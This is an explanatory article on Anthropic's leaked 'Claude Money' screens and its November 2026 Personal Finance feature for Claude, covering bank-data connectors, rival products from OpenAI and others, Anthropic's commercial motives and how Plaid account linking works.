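# Claude Money: Anthropic's September 2026 test of linking bank accounts to Claude

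## What was Claude Money, and how could Claude read financial data before it?

Claude Money was an unreleased section of Anthropic's Claude app for iPhone. Screenshots that appeared in September 2026 showed prompts to link bank accounts and ask Claude about spending and plans. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic released a feature with the same purpose, called Personal Finance, in beta in the United States. Before either appeared, users could upload their bank statements to Claude or connect it to live accounts through several other companies.

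Anthropic is an American AI company, and Claude is both its family of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them. Consumers can use Claude free or subscribe to a Pro, Max or Ultra plan, while Team and Enterprise plans are for organisations. The financial data a user can connect depends on their plan. Personal Finance opened to Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers, according to Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too*, but some older ways of connecting financial data work on a free account. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* is not for household finance but for professionals who research markets and make investment decisions.

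### Some terms

A data aggregator is a company that fetches account data from many banks and passes it, with the customer's consent, to other apps. Budgeting apps commonly get their data this way. Plaid, the US aggregator that Personal Finance uses, connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions, according to Engadget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, notes in *What to consider when sharing your financial data* that people who share account data often share it with at least two companies. These are usually the app and its aggregator.

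Read-only access lets an app see balances and transactions but not move money or change an account. It doesn't limit what the app can learn from the account.

A connector lets Claude fetch data from another company's service, and sometimes act in it. Connectors usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The other company runs a server that offers tools, such as one that returns a balance and one that lists transactions, and Claude chooses the tool that fits the user's question. To connect, the user signs in on the other company's own page and approves the request. Claude then receives an access token, which it uses instead of the user's password and which can be revoked.

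Anthropic opened a directory of connectors in July 2025, and the directory held more than 200 when the company published *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*. Users can also add a service from outside the directory by pasting in its server address. Anthropic calls this a custom connector and limits free users to one.

A feature flag is a switch that lets a company ship an unfinished feature inside an app and show it only to chosen users. Code for an unreleased section can therefore be on many phones without committing the company to a launch.

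### Uploading statements

The simplest way to share financial data with Claude, which requires no link to a bank account, is to download a statement or list of transactions from the bank and attach the file to a chat. Claude accepts PDFs, CSV files and common image formats, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, so a screenshot of a banking app also works. Claude can read Excel workbooks too if the user has turned on code execution and file creation in the account settings.

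With an exported file, nobody holds a link to the bank account. Claude sees only the file and cannot act on the account. The drawback is the repeated work, because an export stops at the day of the download and the user needs a new file to ask about the next month. In American Banker's *Grasshopper Bank lets customers ask Claude about their money*, Pete Chapman, chief technology officer of the digital bank Grasshopper, described a client who used Claude to help write a monthly financial report for her board. Every month she had to download her account data into a spreadsheet and carry the figures over by hand.

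### Live links that only read

Grasshopper, a New York bank, built a link so that such clients would not need the spreadsheet. Its technology partner Narmi wrote the MCP server, and Finextra reported in August 2025 that a small group of business clients had begun to test it. American Banker noted at the launch that no other US bank had publicly announced anything similar. The bank runs the link without an aggregator, which left security to Narmi. Narmi's co-founder Chris Griffin said that MCP as first published had no mechanism for authentication or authorisation. Narmi reused the login checks from its banking software, including two-factor authentication, and gave Claude read-only access.

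Anthropic's *Grasshopper Bank*, the connector's entry in the directory, describes six tools, one each for listing accounts, external accounts, documents, products, scheduled transfers and transactions. None of them can make a payment, so Claude cannot make one through this connector however the user words the request. Grasshopper Bank's *Your Bank. Your AI. Your Insights* adds that any future power to make changes would need a separate agreement with the client.

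At first, clients needed technical skill to set up the link because they had to configure the server themselves. That ended on 14 July 2026 with the directory listing announced in Grasshopper Bank's *Grasshopper Becomes the First Bank Listed in Anthropic's MCP Directory* (2026). Business clients now find Grasshopper inside Claude and sign in, but they need at least a Pro plan and must sign in again every seven days. The bank also tells clients that it no longer controls the data once it leaves the bank's server. There is little evidence of the benefit. The finance chief of one client company says a balance check takes about a minute where it used to take at least five, but her statement appears on the bank's own promotional page.

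For households, the closest thing to Grasshopper's link came from a deal with Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax and the accounting program QuickBooks and owns the credit-score service Credit Karma. Intuit (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in February. Much of it concerned businesses, which would be able to build custom AI agents on Intuit's platform, but Intuit also promised to bring its consumer products into Claude. CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit Financial Intelligence Apps Now Available in Claude* reported their arrival in April.

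Credit Karma is the part that covers everyday spending. According to Intuit, members who link their accounts to Credit Karma and add its connector to Claude can ask Claude to analyse their cash flow and spending over time. They can also ask how paying down a card would affect their credit score. Intuit holds the link to the accounts. Claude has read permission, according to *Intuit Credit Karma Connector Risk* by the security firm PromptArmor. Set-up takes little work for anyone who already uses Credit Karma, and Anthropic makes its directory connectors available on every plan, including the free one.

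The narrower TurboTax connector estimates a refund, creates a checklist of tax documents and passes uploaded documents into the user's TurboTax account. Intuit's *How do I access TurboTax tools in Claude?* describes it as limited to US federal taxes for 2025. The connector can change the contents of a tax file, but it doesn't provide an ongoing view of a bank account.

Plaid also had a Claude connector, which Anthropic presented as a tool for developers who build on Plaid. They could use it to track their usage, diagnose broken bank connections and see where customers gave up during sign-in. Unlike Personal Finance, it did not let households link their own accounts.

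### Links that also make changes

Anthropic warns users that connecting a service gives Claude permission to "access and potentially modify data" there. In budgeting software, that data is mostly the user's own bookkeeping. If Claude deletes a transaction in a budgeting app, it removes the app's record of the purchase but does not change the bank's record.

PocketSmith is a budgeting program of this kind, with more than 380,000 users according to Anthropic's *PocketSmith Complete Access*. In *PocketSmith MCP server*, Wigglesworth (2026) announced the company's MCP server, which launched on 1 April 2026 with a choice between read-only and full access. PocketSmith holds the bank feeds, so a user needs an account there with linked banks before Claude has anything to read. According to PocketSmith's *MCP Server*, read-only access comes with 40 tools, for jobs such as finding forgotten subscriptions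 or projecting a savings balance six months ahead. Full access comes with 66, and the extra tools let Claude create, edit and delete transactions, categories, budget entries and whole accounts. Deletions always need the user's explicit approval, but Claude can make other changes without it unless the user has asked it to check first.

PocketSmith's full-access version is easier to install than its read-only version. The full-access version was in Claude's directory by 25 August 2026, where users could add it in a couple of clicks, according to *MCP server update* (Wigglesworth, 2026). Users have to set up the read-only version by hand as a custom connector. PocketSmith recommends full access to most people.

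Era, a San Francisco company, joined the directory in May 2026 and billed its product, Era Context, as the first personal finance connector there. That seems doubtful because Credit Karma had joined a month earlier, unless Credit Karma counts only as a credit-score service. Era's stronger claim to novelty was that Claude could reorganise a user's finances as well as describe them.

More companies handle the data on this route. Era's *How to connect Claude to your bank account (2026)* lists four steps: open an Era account, sign in to the bank in a window run by an aggregator, add Era Context to Claude, and approve Claude's access on Era's consent screen. Era estimates that this takes about five minutes. The aggregator handles the bank password, and in May Era named Plaid and MX as its aggregators.

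What Claude can then do depends on the user's Era plan, and the terms have changed. In July, Era let free users connect up to two financial accounts, read-only. By November, free users had to enter their two accounts by hand and had to pay for an automatic bank connection. On a paid plan, Claude can recategorise transactions, tag them and write standing rules, such as one that flags any charge over $500. A new rule also applies to past transactions unless the user says otherwise, so a loosely worded request can change years of records, although Era provides a way to undo a rule's effects. The tools in Anthropic's *Era Context* include one for upgrading the user's Era subscription, for which Era requires separate consent.

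Era has been cautious about going beyond reading data to moving money. In August, Era's *The MCP server for your money* advertised transfers between a user's own accounts, each requiring the user's approval, and ruled out bill payments and trades. By November, Era's *Connect any AI agent to your bank accounts* described the same transfers as a private beta, off by default.

Mercury is a financial technology company that provides accounts to businesses, with partner banks supplying the banking services, according to Anthropic's *Mercury*. Because the account is Mercury's own product, the link needs no aggregator, and customers set it up by signing in and granting permissions. Besides reading data, Claude can request a payment to an existing recipient or a transfer between the customer's own Mercury accounts. Mercury says no money moves until a person approves the request inside Mercury, even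 if the customer's own policy would have allowed the payment without approval.

Reimbursements are the exception, because Claude can approve an employee's expense claim if the user has the authority to do so, and Mercury then pays it out with no further step. Changes to categories, notes and budgets also take effect at once. Mercury added these powers to the connector later, possibly after September 2026. Customers who had already connected it as read-only keep read-only access until they authorise it again.

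### What a section built by Anthropic would change

A household that used Era in September 2026 dealt with four companies: its bank, the aggregator, Era and Anthropic. Personal Finance, a section Anthropic built itself, removes Era from that chain, along with the separate account and, for live data, the separate subscription. Only Plaid remains between the bank and Anthropic. Some people gain less from this. Era's connector works with a free Claude account, but Personal Finance does not. Grasshopper and Mercury clients already have a link with no aggregator, so connecting through Plaid would add a company.

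The section would also have a fixed place in the app, so its prompt to link a bank could reach people who would never have browsed a directory of connectors. Anthropic had tried to make connectors easier to find by having Claude suggest suitable ones during conversations, but users still had to install the connector and hold an account with the company behind it.

The biggest change would be in who is responsible. The listings for Era, PocketSmith, Mercury and Grasshopper all carry a caution that Anthropic does not control which tools developers offer and "cannot verify that they will work as intended". That caution would hardly fit Anthropic's own section, where it would choose the tools, set the permissions and pick the aggregator. A user whose link failed would have no outside developer to complain to.

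For users on Era's paid plans, the adviser of record is an Era subsidiary registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Era says that it, not the AI, has regulatory responsibility for the advice. Without Era, Anthropic would have to take on that role or keep its feature from giving regulated advice. Anthropic leaned towards the second option when it released Personal Finance. Engadget reported that the company told users it had not designed the tool to give investment advice.

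## What was seen in September 2026, and what came of it?

The public evidence for Claude Money was a set of iPhone app screenshots posted on 14 September 2026 by TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased app features. They showed only the way into the feature: a new menu entry called Money, beside Chats, Code and Artifacts, and a screen with the words "Understand your money with Claude" that asked the user to link bank accounts. Anthropic had not announced the feature. Fifty-two days later it released Personal Finance, which does what that screen described. Claude Money very probably became Personal Finance, though Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this.

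### What the screens showed

Libertatea's *Noua opțiune pentru Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article that relayed a report by the technology site Android Authority, described a Money section in the app's menu. Its first screen offered information about spending, plans "and more" to users who connected their accounts. The web version of Claude had no such section. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua described the same menu entry and invitation, and added that most users did not have the feature.

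Neither article describes anything beyond that invitation, such as a list of banks, a consent screen, a balance or an answer from Claude about a real purchase. Finance.ua noted that nobody outside the company knew which service would make the link, which banks it would cover or which countries would get it. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Money*, an Italian article from 24 September, raised probably the most important question for a cautious user, whether Claude would only read the accounts or could also move money.

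### Did anyone else find it?

The news site RuntimeWire reported on Claude Money on 14 September, French and Romanian outlets followed the next day, and the security news site BleepingComputer had an article by 17 September. Counting Android Authority, at least nine outlets covered it within eleven days.

That is much weaker confirmation than it looks, because the later articles add almost no evidence beyond the screenshots. Finance.ua names no source. TecnoAndroid credits only itself and describes the same welcome message. Rakt (2026), in *Claude gère déjà votre vie professionnelle*, called the story a rumour. BleepingComputer seems to have known no more than the others, judging by a blogger's response to its article. In *Claude wants your bank feed now, apparently*, claudenews (2026) complained about "how thin the actual details are" and noted that BleepingComputer could not say which banks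 Claude would support or how the connection would work.

Android Authority is the only outlet that may have found the section independently. When Personal Finance came out, Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, called it a feature that the site had "first spotted taking shape in September". Taken literally, this means the site discovered the feature itself, but it could mean only that the site reported on it early. Keverenge doesn't explain how anyone there came across it. A second sighting would make it harder to dismiss the screenshots as a fake or as a fault on one phone. It would not add any detail about the feature, since Libertatea's summary of the Android Authority report describes nothing beyond the same opening screen.

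The later articles did add guesswork. Libertatea wrote that Claude Money might identify recurring payments, summarise balances, spot trends and help with budgets. TecnoAndroid went further, speculating that Claude would build a kind of financial profile of each user and use it to give tailored advice. The headline of Rahmoune (2026), *Claude lance une nouvelle fonctionnalité*, said Claude was launching the feature, but a summary published with the article said only that Claude was preparing it.

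Some of these guesses turned out to be right, but they were easy to make. OpenAI had released Finances in ChatGPT in May. According to Libertatea, it used Plaid to link accounts in the US and reported on spending, balances, subscriptions and investments. Anyone who assumed that Anthropic would build something similar could have predicted most of Personal Finance without seeing a screenshot. Rahmoune, Libertatea and TecnoAndroid all predicted that Claude Money would start in the US, another guess that didn't require a screenshot. Libertatea and TecnoAndroid based it on differences in banking rules between countries, and neither cited anything in the app.

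Libertatea also wrongly described the Era Context and PocketSmith connectors as mainly for professionals. Both companies sell budgeting tools to households.

### How an unfinished screen gets into a public app

A feature flag most likely explains the screenshots. When someone opens an app that uses such flags, the app fetches the settings for that account from the developer's server. If the setting for the new section is off, the menu entry doesn't appear. The developer can turn the setting on for its own staff, then for a small share of customers or a single country, and can turn it off again the same day, all without submitting a new version of the app for Apple to review.

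Outsiders can come across a hidden section in two main ways. The developer may have turned on the flag for their account, either by mistake or as part of a trial, or they may have searched the app's files and forced the flag on themselves. Forcing the flag on can bring up the screen even if the developer has given nobody access, but the buttons may do nothing because the developer's servers can still reject the request. Libertatea, Finance.ua and TecnoAndroid do not say how Money became visible, so either is possible.

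The screenshots are good evidence that Anthropic had designed a section for personal finances, written its opening text and tested it in the main menu. That placement suggests that the company planned something more prominent than another connector in the directory.

The screenshots are poor evidence of a working bank link, because the opening screen would have looked the same if Anthropic had built nothing behind the button. A working link would also have required an arrangement with a data aggregator or with the banks themselves, and servers to receive the account data. Anthropic's engineers may well have had all this running by mid-September, since the release was less than eight weeks away.

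The screenshots also don't show that anyone outside Anthropic was trying the feature. Libertatea, Finance.ua and TecnoAndroid all wrote that the company was "testing" it, but none of them quotes a person who had linked an account. Technology reporters use the word broadly. In November, when Anthropic was opening Personal Finance to paying subscribers, Engadget also wrote that the company had "begun testing" it.

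The screenshots also didn't show when the feature would be released. TecnoAndroid took the lack of a desktop version as a sign that the work was only half done and a launch on every platform was not close. Six weeks later, Anthropic began releasing the feature on the web, desktop, iPhone and Android. The web version may already have existed in September with its feature flag switched off.

### September's questions and November's answers

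Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) answered most of the open questions. The company's support site, the Help Center, listed further limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reported the next day. Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank* also draws on the Help Center. Era sells a competing product and has a reason to stress what Claude cannot do, but its account of the limits on investment accounts and the number of banks matches EconoTimes'.

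| Question | Known in September | Personal Finance at release | Source for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Money | Personal Finance | Anthropic |
| Where it appears | Menu of the iPhone app | Claude's sidebar, on web, desktop, iPhone and Android | Anthropic, EconoTimes |
| Link provider | Unknown | Plaid | Anthropic |
| Countries | Unknown | Subscribers in the US, with US banks only | Anthropic, Era |
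| Number of banks | Unknown | Up to 16 | EconoTimes |
| Plans | Unknown | Pro, Max and Ultra; not Free, Team or Enterprise | EconoTimes |
| Read or write access | Unknown | Read-only | Anthropic |
| Data visible to Claude | Unknown | Bank name; account name, type and last four digits; balances; credit limits; transactions | Anthropic |
| Data not visible | Unknown | Investment holdings and trades; interest rates; account terms | EconoTimes |
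| Length of history | Unknown | Up to two years | Anthropic |
| Use for training | Unknown | Chats in the Personal Finance hub not used; the user's privacy settings apply elsewhere | Anthropic |

Not all eligible subscribers could use the feature right away, because Anthropic is releasing it gradually. Companies usually do this with the same kind of flag that hides an unfinished section. Anthropic's instructions start from when Personal Finance appears in the user's sidebar. EconoTimes reported that the company had set no date for completing the US release or for opening the feature in other countries.

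Anthropic's example shows how it expects people to use the feature. A user whose payday is ten days away asks where the month's money went. Claude adds up $4,309.37 of spending across the linked accounts, more than half of it on rent and utilities and $1,024.51 on food and drink. The user then asks whether that is more than usual and what will be left before payday. Claude checks earlier months, points out a membership renewal, finds four payments due from the checking account and calculates that $1,393.22 will be left. These figures come from a promotional page and don't measure how often Claude gets such sums right.

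The example covers spending and plans, the two subjects named on the September screen. Anthropic says users can also ask Claude to look for double charges, unexpected fees and bills that have gradually risen over the year, or to build a spending chart, a calendar of payments due or a dashboard they can keep adjusting.

### What Claude still cannot see

The gaps are largest for debts and investments. According to EconoTimes, Claude can read the balance of a loan but not its interest rate or terms. A homeowner who asks whether refinancing a mortgage would save money would have to type in the current rate and the years remaining. The same is true of credit cards. Anthropic suggests asking Claude what an APR (the yearly interest rate on a debt) is and what the user's own has cost this year. Claude can explain the term and add up the interest charges among the transactions, but it cannot look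 up the rate, so a user who wants to know which of two cards charges more has to supply both rates.

Claude can see the total in an investment account but not the shares or funds that make it up, so it can't tell whether most of someone's savings are in one company's stock. EconoTimes and Era do not mention retirement accounts by name, but if one counts as an investment account, Claude would presumably see only its balance. Claude's limited view of investments is a real difference from ChatGPT, whose users could already ask for help keeping track of their investments, according to Finance.ua. Engadget nonetheless judged the two products to have broadly the same features.

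Claude also sees only the accounts that the user chooses to link, so its total for the month leaves out purchases on an unlinked card. Users can't link foreign accounts, which matters to people who have moved to the US and still keep savings in their home country. Era offers its own connector as a remedy, with links to banks in more than 40 countries.

EconoTimes reports that balances from linked accounts may run a day or two behind the bank's records, which is long enough to matter to someone who wants to know whether a payment will clear tomorrow. Anthropic advises users to ask which transactions a number is based on and to check important figures with the bank.

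Users also have to start their plans afresh in each conversation. According to Era, Anthropic says it built Claude to keep conversations that draw on linked accounts out of its memory and not to look them up afterwards. Someone who works out a savings target with Claude in November would have to explain it again in December.

### Is Personal Finance the same feature as Claude Money?

Anthropic's announcement explains what Personal Finance does, what it can see and how to start using it, but doesn't use the name Money or mention the September screenshots. The explicit connection comes from the journalist Keverenge, whose article presents the release as the official arrival of what Android Authority had seen in September but cites no statement from Anthropic to support this.

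There is still a strong case that the September screen and the November release are the same product. Both have the same purpose and their own section in Claude's main navigation. The screen offered to help people "understand your money", and Anthropic's announcement says that Personal Finance "helps you understand your money", although any budgeting app might use that phrase. The timing also fits, since a company with a finished-looking opening screen in mid-September could plausibly have a beta ready by early November. Otherwise, Anthropic was building two separate bank-linking sections for the same app at the same time, which seems unlikely.

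The change of name is only weak evidence against this, because companies often rename features before release. There is more reason to doubt how much of the September version survived, since Anthropic may have tried several designs and released one quite different from the one in the screenshots.

The November answers therefore describe Personal Finance and may not apply to Claude Money. Anthropic may have used Plaid from the start or chosen it later. The September version may also have had read-only access, but nobody outside the company has shown how the feature behind the button worked.

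## Why would Anthropic want users to link their bank accounts?

Anthropic gave no reasons in September, and in November it described only what Personal Finance does for users. Most of the commercial motives below therefore come from analysts or from inference. The most likely motives are to compete with OpenAI, which already had a similar feature, and to give people a reason to keep paying for Claude by helping them with questions about money. Short-term revenue is a weaker explanation because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

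### Rivals were already doing it

At least two competitors were already linking accounts through Plaid when the screenshots appeared. Perplexity, an AI search company, started with brokerage accounts in March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*. It added checking, savings, credit card and loan accounts on 14 May, according to The Next Web.

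OpenAI announced Finances in ChatGPT the next day. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* reported that the company had already hired the team behind Hiro Finance, an AI budgeting start-up, to develop money tools. Finances opened first to US subscribers on Pro, the highest plan at the time, and reached the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

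OpenAI took its next steps between the Money screenshots and Anthropic's release. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list a feature added on 21 September that lets Plus and Pro users see their credit score from the credit bureau Experian without linking a bank. On 2 October, OpenAI began opening Finances to US users on its Free and Go plans. When Anthropic released Personal Finance a month later, it was charging for something that many ChatGPT users could get for free.

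Google's Gemini also reaches people's finances through banks. Britain's Starling Bank runs its own assistant on Gemini and has been adding tasks such as creating savings plans, according to EMARKETER's *Rocket Money launches an Anthropic-powered virtual assistant*.

The dates fit the idea that Anthropic was catching up, but they don't prove it, because nobody outside the company knows when work on Claude Money began. It could have been before May.

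### How many people want this?

OpenAI's main evidence of demand is that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions, financial planning and similar purposes. It published that figure on the day Finances opened, so the figure doesn't measure how many people have linked an account. It also doesn't show how many of the 200 million live in the US, the only country where they could link one. Robinson (2026), in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, repeated the figure, but he is Plaid's chief technology officer and was promoting the same launch.

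Stablecoin Insider's *How People Use LLMs for Finance in 2026* (2026) drew on the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's research on how people use Claude. In May 2026, financial advice made up 1.79% of US conversations with Claude and was the fourth most common work task in the country. Finance of all kinds made up at least 5.9%. The index sorts conversations by the tasks of different occupations, so some of these users were probably professionals rather than people asking about their own finances.

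Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many users have linked a bank account. The nearest figure is for Plaid as a whole, which most US consumers have used to link a bank account to a financial app, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). That makes the sign-in screen familiar, but someone who once linked an account to set up a payment app may still not want a chatbot to read two years of purchases.

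EMARKETER notes that few consumers have cared deeply about budgeting tools, and even fewer about virtual assistants. In its 2025 survey of mobile banking features, the most popular personal finance feature was a list of recurring charges, and only 34% of respondents called that "extremely valuable". Mint, probably the best-known free budgeting app in the US, closed in 2024, and its owner Intuit pointed users to Credit Karma.

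AI might change this by removing the effort. A budgeting app shows charts that the user has to interpret, while a chatbot can answer the user's question directly. Younger people already seem willing to try it. EMARKETER puts the use of AI for financial decisions at 77% among Gen Z and 72% among millennials. Those figures cover any use of AI, though, including questions that don't require a bank link, such as how a pension works.

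Tom's Guide's *'What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI'* (2026) collected mostly negative reactions to OpenAI's launch from X and Reddit, including one from a user who said it sounded like malware. These reactions are weak evidence of public opinion. The reporter warned that X is full of bots, one of the Reddit threads he cited had four comments, and the main ChatGPT forums were hardly discussing the launch.

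### How a bank link could pay for itself

The first commercial reason is that linked accounts let a chatbot give better answers. OpenAI's announcement compares ChatGPT's responses, with and without linked accounts, to a request for a plan to save a little more. Without them, ChatGPT suggests eating out less and cancelling unused subscriptions. With them, it finds about $1,620 of spending on restaurants and drinks since February and proposes cuts across five categories that would save about $705 a month. The example is promotional, but account data does make a difference. Dylan Lerner, an analyst at Javelin Strategy, told American Banker that a chatbot without it has to ask the user about every dollar.

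Linking bank accounts may make using Claude a habit, though this is an inference. A person may ask Claude to explain a mortgage once, but balances change every day and bills arrive every month. Someone who finds it useful to ask how much money they will have left before payday has a reason to ask again two weeks later, and may use Claude for other things while the app is open.

Stored financial details could make an assistant harder to leave. When users tell ChatGPT about a mortgage, a savings goal or a loan from their parents, it can save the information as "financial memories" and use it in later conversations about money. A user who switched to another assistant would have to explain those details again.

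This part of the argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Claude is designed not to remember chats that used linked accounts, so a departing user would leave little behind. Relinking the same banks in ChatGPT would be fairly quick, especially since both companies use Plaid.

Lerner suggested that OpenAI might have started with its top plan to sell more Pro subscriptions, to limit early use or to recover what it pays for the account data. Anthropic could have restricted Personal Finance to paid plans for the same reasons. But OpenAI dropped its restriction in less than five months, which makes a bank link a weaker reason to subscribe to Claude. The feature may do more to keep Anthropic's existing subscribers than to attract new ones.

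Anthropic promised not to run advertisements or sponsored recommendations in Personal Finance, which rules out another source of income. It also said it has no credit cards, loans or savings accounts of its own to sell, "so your money questions get a straight answer". Engadget took this as a contrast with OpenAI's advertising policy. OpenAI also plans, with Intuit's help, to let users get a credit card recommendation, check their approval odds and apply. Lenders often pay for such referrals, but OpenAI did not say whether it would take a fee.

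Anthropic has also hinted at doing business with financial firms. Engadget reports that Anthropic is exploring how Claude could work alongside licensed professionals and regulated firms on financial advice, and that it has invited banks and wealth managers to get in touch. Those firms could become paying customers, so Personal Finance may be partly a demonstration for them. This is an inference, since Anthropic hasn't described what such an arrangement would look like.

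### How much is at stake for Anthropic

Household subscriptions are a small part of Anthropic's business. Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, about 17% of the company's revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which is based on a confidential copy of Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO). Customers who pay by usage brought in about $3.8 billion. The household share may be below 17%, since organisations buy subscriptions too.

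Business revenue has grown a lot since then. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and 74% of it came from customers spending at least $100,000 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). All other customers, from small companies to students on a Pro plan, brought in a little over $4 billion. Anthropic expects usage-based payments to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

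Anthropic's weakness with consumers gives it a reason to try helping with household budgets. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026), Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". A large base of households would also make Anthropic less dependent on its five largest customers, which supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

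Anthropic's share listing may explain when it released Personal Finance. The company filed confidentially in June, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and submitted its public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It released Personal Finance ten days later. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Engadget thought the listing probably had a lot to do with the timing of the announcement.

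That is a reporter's guess, though a reasonable one. A new consumer product could help change the minds of investors who saw Claude as a tool for offices, but it could not improve the financial statements they were reading, which ran only to 30 September. The listing explains the release date better than it explains the feature, which would have made sense as a response to OpenAI even if Anthropic had stayed private.

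### What banks could lose

When a customer links an account to Claude, the bank keeps the deposits and still processes the payments, but it may lose direct contact with the customer. A customer who checks spending in the bank's own app can see the bank's offer of a loan or a savings account, but one who asks Claude may not open the app at all. Lerner worries that chatbots could win customers' "share of mind" and leave banks as little more than the underlying infrastructure.

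Banks used to have an advantage over chatbots because only banks, and companies with similar access, had up-to-date account data, while chatbot users had to upload files. EMARKETER argues that live links reduce that advantage and that customers' greater trust in banks may not protect the banks for long. It advises banks to make their services easier to use with AI tools or to build equally capable tools of their own.

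Grasshopper has connected its business accounts to Claude. Charles Schwab, the US brokerage and bank, instead blocks outside agents that can complete financial tasks independently and has built its own assistant, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic links Claude to Plaid for finance guidance*. Personal Finance doesn't fall under that ban because it is read-only. Read-only access also limits the threat to banks for now, since a customer who takes Claude's suggestion to move $500 into savings still has to make the transfer through the bank.

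### Rocket Money buys from a competitor

Budgeting apps are more exposed than banks, because explaining people's spending is much of what they sell. Era, which had built its product to plug into Claude, now calls Personal Finance "a good first look" and presents itself as the fuller version. Rocket Money competes with Claude but also relies on it. Its app tracks spending and cancels unwanted subscriptions for millions of people, and its new assistant, Rowan, runs on Claude.

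Rowan monitors a customer's finances and sends a text message when something needs attention. The customer replies in ordinary language, and Rowan can then cancel a subscription, negotiate a bill or set up automatic transfers. Rocket Money has offered Rowan to selected subscribers on a new plan, Premium Plus. EMARKETER warned that texts about non-urgent tasks could annoy people more than help them.

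According to Anthropic's *How Rocket Money built its personal finance agent with Claude*, a small Claude model first reads each request and sends it to a subagent, a program with a single job. Most subagents use a mid-sized model, with a larger one for harder financial questions. Cancellations run as ordinary code where possible, and an agent repairs the code when a company changes its website. Rocket Money reported almost no invented answers in Rowan's beta test, but the claim comes from Anthropic's marketing and isn't supported by an error count.

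Anthropic therefore supplies Rocket Money and competes with it. It earns usage fees when Rowan answers a customer's question, and a subscription if the customer pays for Claude and asks there instead. A customer who subscribes to Claude may decide that one assistant is enough and leave Rocket Money.

Rocket Money's defence is that Rowan can act for the user. Personal Finance can point out a forgotten gym membership, but the user has to cancel it. Aaron Dignan, who runs product and AI at Rocket Money, also expects people to use a handful of specialised agents for the major roles in their lives rather than one agent for everything. Anthropic published that prediction in a case study before it began selling a general assistant with a money section.

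Switching suppliers would not remove the conflict. Dignan and his head of AI engineering have worked with every major model, so they could probably rebuild Rowan on another one. If they chose OpenAI's, they would be buying from the company that offers Finances in ChatGPT.

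## How does a bank account get connected to a chatbot?

In the United States, a chatbot usually gets bank data through a data aggregator. The user signs in to the bank and agrees to share certain accounts, and the aggregator gives the chatbot's developer an access token for fetching the data. The September screenshots of Claude Money did not show a link provider's name, but Personal Finance works this way, with Plaid as the aggregator.

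### Linking an account

Plaid's *Introduction to Transactions* describes the developer's side of the process. Replit's *Connect Plaid*, a guide from a company that makes app-building tools, shows what the user sees. The usual order is:

1. The user asks to link an account. The app's server tells Plaid what kind of data it wants and how many days of history.
2. A Plaid window called Link opens inside the app, and the user picks a bank from a searchable list.
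3. The user signs in with the bank, normally on the bank's own page, and passes any security check.
4. The user chooses which accounts to share, for example a checking account but not a savings account.
5. The bank authorises Plaid to fetch data from those accounts.
6. Plaid issues a temporary token, which the app's server exchanges for a lasting access token.
7. The app uses the access token to fetch balances and transactions, and Plaid keeps checking the bank for new ones.

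An access token covers one person's connection to one bank, so someone who links three banks creates three tokens. The first request for transactions often returns nothing, because Plaid needs time to collect them. An app can show the latest 30 days while it waits for the rest.

Plaid collects 90 days of history unless the developer asks for more, up to a maximum of 730 days, which matches Claude's two-year limit. Developers have to choose the length at the start because Plaid cannot extend the history of an existing link. To get a longer history, the user would have to connect the bank again.

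Claude's inability to see investment holdings, by contrast, seems to be Anthropic's choice, because Plaid offers investment data as a separate product.

### Ending the connection

Users can disconnect a bank in Claude at any time, Keverenge reported. They can also do it on Plaid's website, Plaid Portal. Some banks have a permissions page too, which they can build with Plaid's tools, according to Plaid (2026). Disconnecting stops new data from being shared, but users have to make a separate request to delete what Plaid already holds.

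Plaid Portal shows which apps a person has connected and what types of data each one receives, according to Plaid. People can use it to look for forgotten links, although it wouldn't show any that run through another aggregator, such as MX.

Plaid displays the portal prominently on its website because a class-action settlement requires it to, according to a January 2022 article from The Verge copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Users had accused Plaid of taking more financial data than it needed and selling their transaction histories. The accusations remain unproven, since a settlement is not a court finding. Plaid now says it shares data only to provide the services a user chooses, to prevent fraud, or with the user's consent.

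### The older method: handing over the password

Before banks offered sign-in pages for this purpose, customers gave the aggregator their bank username and password. The aggregator stored them, signed in as the customer and copied the balances and transactions from the bank's web pages. This method, called screen scraping, needs no cooperation from the bank, so aggregators could cover thousands of banks that had no other way to share data.

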